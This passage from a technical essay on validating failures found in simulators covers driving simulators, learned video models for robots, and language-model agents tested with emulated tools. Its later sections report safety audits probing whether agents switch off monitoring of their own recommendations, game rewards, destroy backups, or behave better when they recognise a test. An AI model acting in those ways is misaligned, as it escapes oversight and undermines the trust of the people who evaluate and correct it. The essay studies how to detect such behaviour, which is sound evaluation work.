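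The agreement rule does remove artefacts that shouldn't be reported as faults in the driving system. In BeamNG, for instance, the car often moved into the left lane shortly before the end of the road, which didn't happen in the other two simulators.

But the rule can also discard real failures. Suppose a real car would fail in 20 of 1,000 scenarios. Each of two simulators reproduces 60% of those failures and wrongly reports a failure in 5% of the other scenarios. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

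| Failures kept | Real failures | False positives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from one simulator | 12 | 49 | 20% | 60% |
| Only those in both | 7 | 2 or 3 | 75% | 36% |
| Those in either | 17 | 96 | 15% | 84% |

Keeping only shared failures greatly reduces false alarms, but it loses five of the 12 real failures that a single simulator had found. The simulators' errors also may not be independent, because Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and rigid-body physics. If they share errors, agreement between them is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

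Digital siblings, the older two-simulator method mentioned in connection with flaky tests, has the advantage that its predictions can be compared with a separate target. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) used BeamNG and Udacity to predict failures in a third simulator modelled on a 1:16-scale electric car. They used two simulators partly because Borg and colleagues had found inconsistent safety violations when testing a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC.

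Biagiola and colleagues generated 10,260 tests and grouped the roads by the number of bends and the sharpness of the tightest one. For each group, they multiplied the failure probabilities from the two simulators. They then measured how well the product correlated with failures in the target, using three driving networks, each in two versions.

The combination correlated better than either simulator alone in four of the six cases, but the gain was small. Averaged over all six, the correlation was 0.55 for the combination, 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity. The combination therefore mainly protects a tester from choosing the worse simulator, which is useful because the tester usually doesn't know in advance which one that is.

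Multiplying the probabilities also makes real but intermittent failures look rarer. If a car fails half the time in each simulator, the combined probability is 25%. This is most likely to happen on roads near the boundary between passing and failing.

Neither study checked its shared failures on a physical car. Biagiola and colleagues took their target from Donkey Car, an open-source framework for small self-driving cars. Lambertenghi and colleagues extended the simulator from the same framework for their tests, and its verdict was wrong in three of the six rows of their table. MultiSim treats a failure in all three simulators as a true defect, which seems a reasonable working rule but remains untested.

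Agreement between simulators is therefore most useful for setting priorities. Engineers can look first at failures that occur in several simulators and keep a separate list of those that occur in only one, noting what that simulator models differently. An extension of MultiSim makes such a list harder to keep because it predicts which roads the simulators will disagree on and discards them without running them. On a map of the tested roads for DAVE-2, the predicted disagreements fell mostly between the passing and failing areas, where knowing what a real car does would be most useful.

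### Video models that stand in for a robot's surroundings

For robots that handle objects, the confirming simulator can be a learned video model. It predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands, and the robot's control policy uses the predicted images to choose its next command. The policy is the real one, unlike in DREAMTEST, where a copy of the agent drives.

Learning the simulator from video avoids programming the physics of every cup and towel, but the training videos can introduce errors. If most of them show successful grasps, the model may show the gripper lifting a cup that would have slipped. If a cup disappears from the predicted images halfway through a task, the policy may fail for a reason that couldn't occur on a real table.

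The obvious check is to run the same policies on a physical robot. Researchers often summarise such a comparison with a correlation. Sadeghi and colleagues mention work by Kadian and colleagues, for example, who compared a navigation network's results in simulation and reality this way. A high correlation shows that the simulator can help to choose between policies, but it says much less about individual failures. Here is an invented example with 100 trials per policy:

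| Policy | Failures on the physical robot | Failures in the video model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 15 |
| C | 60 | 25 |
| D | 80 | 35 |

The correlation is perfect, and the model ranks all four policies correctly. But it shows only 35 failures for policy D, so it misses at least 45 of the 80 real ones. It could miss all 20 of policy A's real failures, since the five it shows might be in trials where the physical robot succeeds.

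To find out, the tester has to run paired trials in which the physical robot and the video model start from the same arrangement of objects, and record whether both succeed, both fail or only one fails. If the physical trials are a random sample, the tester can also use prediction-powered inference to correct the model's average failure rate, though this won't identify which of its failures are real.

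### Choosing a few physical tests

Suppose a team has 200 failures confirmed in a simulator and time for 20 physical tests. The 20 most severe crashes would be a poor choice, because a search for failures favours scenarios in which the simulator overestimates the danger, just as it favours those in which a surrogate does.

Measurements that don't need a full scenario are a sensible place to start. The team can send recorded steering and braking commands to both the real and the simulated car, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did, and compare turning radius and stopping distance. A 45% error in turning radius would be a reason to correct the simulator and repeat the confirmation runs before using any of the 20 tests.

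The 20 tests could then be divided according to what the team wants to learn:

| Tests | How to choose them | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At random from the 200 failures | The share of simulator failures that recur |
| 5 | From serious failures on which simulators disagree | Which simulator is right in those cases |
| 5 | From simulator passes with difficult lighting, surfaces or sensor conditions | Failures that the simulator hides |

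Only the first group gives an estimate of the share of the 200 failures that would recur, and the estimate is rough. If seven of the ten failures recur, the 95% interval is about 40% to 89%. A random draw can also consist mostly of near-duplicates. If the team cares more about covering different kinds of failure, it can pick one from each behaviour group, but the result no longer estimates the share of the 200 that would recur.

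The five passes can reveal a hidden failure but can't rule one out. For example, a team that took only simulator failures to the track would never have tried the camera-based system in the unfamiliar room.

Many failures are too dangerous to repeat unchanged with a real car. A team can use a soft dummy, lower the speed or add a virtual pedestrian to the real camera images. Each change creates a new scenario, so the team should also run the modified version in the simulator and compare the two results. Measuring the smallest distance to the obstacle also helps. If the car stops 0.4 metres away when the simulator predicted 2 metres, the measurement shows a discrepancy that a pass would hide.

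If a failure doesn't recur on the physical car, the team can replace one part at a time to find the cause. Driving the car with simulated sensor data tests the effect of the images, and giving the planner the true positions of obstacles tests the effect of detection. The team should keep the failure in its records, along with the physical result, because a few clean runs may have missed an intermittent fault.

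### Wording the claim

Most of the 200 failures will never be tested physically, so the wording has to show how far each one has been checked. The examples below are invented.

| Evidence | A claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Surrogate score only | "The surrogate ranks this scenario 12th of 3,000 for risk of failure." |
| Failure in a simple simulator | "The car hits the pedestrian in simulator A, which gives the software the pedestrian's true position." |
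| Failure in a detailed simulator | "The car hit the pedestrian in 9 of 10 runs in simulator B, version 2.1." |
| Failure in two simulators | "The collision occurs in simulators B and C. We have not tried it with a physical car." |
| Failure in mixed reality | "The physical car failed to stop for a virtual pedestrian in 4 of 8 runs." |
| Failure in a physical test | "The car hit a soft dummy in 3 of 10 runs at 30 km/h on a dry track." |
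| Random sample of simulator failures | "Of ten simulator failures drawn at random, seven recurred on the track (95% interval 40% to 89%)." |

Testers need to report passes as carefully as failures. A tester who finds no collisions in 300 random scenarios in simulator B can defensibly report that result. To claim that the car avoids pedestrians, the tester would also need evidence that scenarios which would cause collisions in the real world also cause them in simulator B.

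## Language-model agents tested in emulated environments

A language-model agent acts through tools such as an e-mail account, a command line or a bank's payment service. It sends a command, reads the tool's reply and decides what to do next. An agent tested on live accounts could lose money or leak messages, and building a working copy of every service takes a long time.

Testers often use a second language model, the emulator, in place of the agent's tools. If the agent asks for the files in a folder, the emulator writes a list that looks like a real computer's output, although no such folder exists. As with the video models used for robots, only the agent's surroundings are simulated. The emulator is the surrogate, and the target environment is a working shell, mail server or bank account.

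The oracle, which checks the transcript for unsafe actions by the agent, is often a language model too. This adds a second source of error, since the emulator may produce a reply that no real tool would give, and the oracle may misinterpret what the agent did.

### ToolEmu

Ruan and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 with ToolEmu, which uses GPT-4 to emulate 311 tools in 144 test cases. A language model then evaluates the agent's behaviour, giving more weight to severe harm. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) describe ToolEmu in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a survey of 40 benchmarks. They put the time needed at about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours for real sandboxes, which are isolated environments with working tools.

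Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Human reviewers accepted 68.8% of the flagged failures as real-world risks. Li and colleagues call the other 31.2% a false-positive rate, but it is one minus the precision, or the share of flags that were wrong. The true false-positive rate must be lower. If the safest agent's flags were as accurate as the average, about 11 of the 34 flags in its 144 cases were wrong. If no failures were missed, that makes 11 false alarms in about 120 passing cases, or 9%.

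The 68.8% is also based on human judgments of plausibility, which are weaker evidence than a confirmation run because a reviewer can easily accept a convincing reply that the real tool would never give. The figure leaves out failures that the emulation missed.

Li and colleagues suspect that less realistic environments make agents look too safe. They point to OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark with real tools in isolated containers, where agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that offered an opportunity for harm. The comparison with ToolEmu's 23.9% is weak because that figure is for the safest agent and the tasks differ. Benchmarks can also disagree for reasons other than emulation. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks without emulators, the safety rankings agreed no better than chance. Measuring the effect of emulation would require giving the same agent the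 same tasks with both emulated and working tools.

### Audits with invented tools

Newer systems also let a model invent the scenario. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open-source tool in which a tester writes a short instruction and an "auditor" model builds the scenario from it. In one example, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator and gives the agent access to a file that controls the monitoring of the agent's recommendations, to see whether the agent will switch the monitoring off. According to Anthropic, the auditor's possible actions include creating tools, writing the tools' replies and rolling the conversation back to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

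Petri's auditor can go back and try again, so Petri works like the searches for driving failures, and its results don't give a failure rate. Anthropic likewise says the overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, though they can help compare models.

The auditor can also cause the behaviour it is testing for. In tests of whether agents would report wrongdoing on their own initiative, it sometimes asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know. An agent that then contacts the authorities may only be responding to the hint. Early versions of the auditor also invented tools with vague names and no clear function, and Anthropic says tool realism "remains imperfect".

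*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool that measures how often a given behaviour occurs across many generated scenarios. One model writes the scenarios and another plays both the user and the tools. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as an occurrence of the behaviour.

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge by labelling 40 transcripts by hand. The scores from the best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and the two agreed most often at the top and bottom of the scale. This is good evidence that the judge's scores match human scores, though the team had refined the judge's prompts partly on that model's mistakes. The check doesn't test whether the emulator is realistic, because the people and the judge read the same replies invented by the emulator.

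They also tested ten models instructed to behave oddly, for example by flattering users. Bloom scored nine of them clearly higher than the same model without the instructions. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, which the ordinary model already did about as often. However, the result depended on which model played the user and tools. For one quirk, growing ever more cheerful, the gap in scores was about 6 points with Opus 4.1 in that role and about 1 point with GPT-5.

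A transcript may be enough evidence of behaviour such as flattery, which doesn't require working tools. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that Bloom can't capture behaviour that depends on actual consequences, such as changes to real files. For those cases, a tester would want to know how many flagged failures happen again with working tools. Few such figures seem to have been published, and neither ToolEmu's human ratings nor the agreement between Bloom's judge and people can replace them.

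### How accurately models predict tool results

Other researchers have compared emulated results directly with real ones, without involving an agent. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. For each call, a model received the stored data and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The researchers then compared the prediction with the result of running the code.

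| Changes the call makes to the data | Calls | Data exactly right | Reply exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% | 66–84% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% | 10–96% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 12.5–81.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% | 8–74% |

(Each range runs from the worst model to the best. The lowest figures for replies come from two models that often left out part of the required format.)

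The models were good at predicting when nothing should change but poor at predicting what should change. Some of the success in the first row may come from a tendency to predict no change, since many models also predicted none when the call should have changed five or more values.

The errors are also hard to see. Among the calls with at least three changes where the predicted data were wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of cases. An agent that reads "order cancelled" cannot detect that the emulator has left the order open, and neither can a judge or human reviewer who reads only the transcript.

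These figures probably overstate the number of errors that matter for safety. A prediction with one wrong timestamp counts as wrong, and no model can predict a timestamp that the program takes from the clock. The seven models also answered without extended reasoning. But the test was easier than an audit in other ways, because the models had the tool's code and a fresh, correct copy of the data for every call. In an audit, the emulator often must infer the current state from the conversation, so an early mistake can carry over into later replies.

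A common emulator mistake was missing side effects. Li and colleagues list destructive side effects among the main ways agents misuse tools. If deleting a customer's record also cancels the customer's open orders, an emulator that omits the cancellations will hide most of the harm.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to act as environments, also uses real results as the standard, but its test for terminal output is looser. Its grading rules require file sizes and version numbers to fall within reasonable ranges. Such output may be good enough for training an agent, but a plausible wrong number can determine whether deleting a file counts as a mistake. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, treats whether a synthetic environment works at all and whether its tools behave like the real ones as separate questions, because a task can run even when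 the tools behave differently.

A language model's rating of the emulator is weaker evidence than either comparison. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a language model graded 100 simulated conversations and gave the tool replies 3.77 out of 5, the lowest of six scores. The paper describes this as sufficient for training. A grader without the real results would miss many of the errors that Liu and colleagues found, because the replies themselves were correct.

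### False positives and false negatives

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server. It deletes a folder of old backups, and the judge reports that the agent has destroyed the only copy. Errors in a case like this could lead the judge to report a false failure or miss a real one.

| Source of error | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible reply | The emulator confirms a deletion that a real shell would reject because the command lacks a required option | The emulator reports an error for a command that would work |
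| Permissions | The emulator lets the agent delete files that its real account can't touch | The emulator invents a rule that protects the folder |
| State that changes between calls | The agent makes a copy first, but the copy is missing from the next file list | The deleted folder reappears in the next file list |
| Judge | The judge confuses the backup folder with a temporary one that the agent was free to delete | The judge believes the agent's claim that it made a copy |
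| Auditor | The simulated user pushes the agent to delete the folder | The folder is so well hidden that the agent never finds it |
| Test recognition | The agent deletes the folder because it thinks nothing is real | The agent asks for permission because it suspects a test |

Missing permission checks mostly cause false positives. Li and colleagues note that emulated tools have no mechanism for enforcing safety rules, so an emulated bank may approve a transfer that the real one would block. An emulator can also make an agent look safe by inventing a restriction that blocks an action the real environment would have accepted. *GlobeBench* (2026) reports that the errors Liu and colleagues analysed include such restrictions.

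A finding can still be true even if the emulator gave an impossible reply. If a real shell had rejected the first delete command, the agent might have added the missing option and deleted the folder anyway. The agent did make its decision in response to what it had read, but the tester still has to find out whether a working system would ever lead it to the same decision.

Judge models also make errors. In Petri, they occasionally marked a transcript as misaligned when it wasn't under the scoring rules, apparently because it contained something else worth reporting. They also invented details, though much less often once they had to quote the relevant passages before writing a summary. Li and colleagues list some known biases, including a 15% inflation of scores for longer answers and a 5% to 7% preference for a model's own output. In Bloom's published benchmarks, Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios,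 simulated the tools and judged the results. When the same model is both emulator and judge, it may well miss its own mistakes, such as an omitted permission check.

### Agents that recognise a test

Unlike a parking agent, a language-model agent can behave better because it suspects a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that test recognition may lead testers to overestimate safety. Test recognition can also increase during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that signs of it rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model from the same training run.

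Some of the clues that an agent is being tested come from the emulation, such as tool replies that contradict each other. Others come from the scenario, which may seem odd if it gives the agent both secret files and unusual authority. A tester can remove the emulation's clues but may need the odd scenario to provoke the behaviour being tested.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise implausible messages. Together, the two changes led to a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test. Recognition that the models did not write down may have fallen by less.

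For most models, the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same, which could mean that recognition had hidden few failures. But the rewritten scenarios also placed the opportunities for bad behaviour later and among ordinary material, and some agents missed them. This probably explains part of the drop in unprompted actions by several models. When an agent misses the opportunity, a tester should count the run as inconclusive, because the agent never had to choose whether to misbehave.

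Real material from deployment makes a test more convincing. Anthropic gave its auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code in audits for reward hacking, where an agent games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The audits' win rate in realism comparisons rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of hacking didn't change significantly, so the less realistic audits seem to have given similar results for that behaviour. Anthropic also offers an add-on for the third version of Petri, called Dish, which can run tests with the model's real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. This makes a test harder for the model to recognise, but an emulated reply may still differ from what the real tool would return.

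### Confirming a flagged case

To confirm a flagged failure, the tester has to replace the emulator with working tools and check the judge's verdict independently:

1. Read the transcript and find the replies that the failure depends on.
2. Rebuild the case in an isolated sandbox with working software, realistic data and the permissions the agent would have in use.
3. Test the sandbox before the agent uses it.
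4. Replay the agent's recorded commands to see whether the tools allow them.
5. Run the agent afresh, several times, with a counting rule fixed in advance.
6. Check the final state with code or have a person do it.

The first step can save a lot of work. If a person sees that the judge confused two folders, the tester has nothing to rebuild. If the failure depends on a reply that no working system could give, the tester can record an emulator error, though it may still be worth rerunning the agent with a corrected reply.

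A sandbox needs its own tests because it can run without errors and still give wrong results. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a database sandbox with four silent faults. One ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that used one in a filter received every record. Another always returned the most compliant records first, which put the out-of-scope records beyond the agent's reach and completely hid the behaviour the study was meant to measure. The researchers found this fault by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent; no test had failed. They had to discard 51 runs and then wrote a script of 15 checks to run before collecting data.

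For the backup case, similar checks would include trying to delete a folder without the required option or without permission, and listing the files after each change. The tester knows the correct result of each check and can compare it with the result obtained.

Replaying the recorded commands in the real shell checks the emulator's responses, but only a fresh run tests what the agent does there. If the shell accepts the commands but the agent deletes the backups in only one of ten fresh runs, the failure is possible but intermittent. If the shell rejects them, the fresh runs show whether the agent finds another way to delete the backups. Gupta and colleagues also found that scenarios with mid-range average scores varied most between repeats, so a single run is weak evidence in those cases.

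A sandbox actually runs the agent's commands, which were harmless in emulation because nothing carried them out, so the tester has to contain the agent before the first replay. The sandbox should hold no live passwords or customer data, and its network should reach only the test services inside it. The tester should keep logs on a separate machine where the agent can't edit them. Someone should be able to stop the run at once, and each new run should start from a clean copy of the sandbox.

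A script can then check whether the backup folder still exists and whether there is another copy. Li and colleagues consider such checks reliable but hard to extend to new types of risk. For example, a person has to judge whether the agent deceived its user. A judge model can help sort the transcripts, but Gupta and colleagues warn that such models may be unable to determine whether code works or whether an agent completed a task.

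If the agent behaves well in the sandbox, the tester should look for signs that it recognised the test before recording the predicted failure as a false positive. An almost empty mailbox or a company called "Example Ltd" could reveal the test as easily as a strange tool reply.

Rebuilding every case may take too long. At eight hours each, the 34 flagged cases in the ToolEmu example would take 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Cases that use the same tools can share a sandbox, which reduces the setup time per case. If rebuilding them all would still take too long, the tester can rebuild random samples of the flagged cases and of the emulated passes, and use the results to correct the emulated failure rate.
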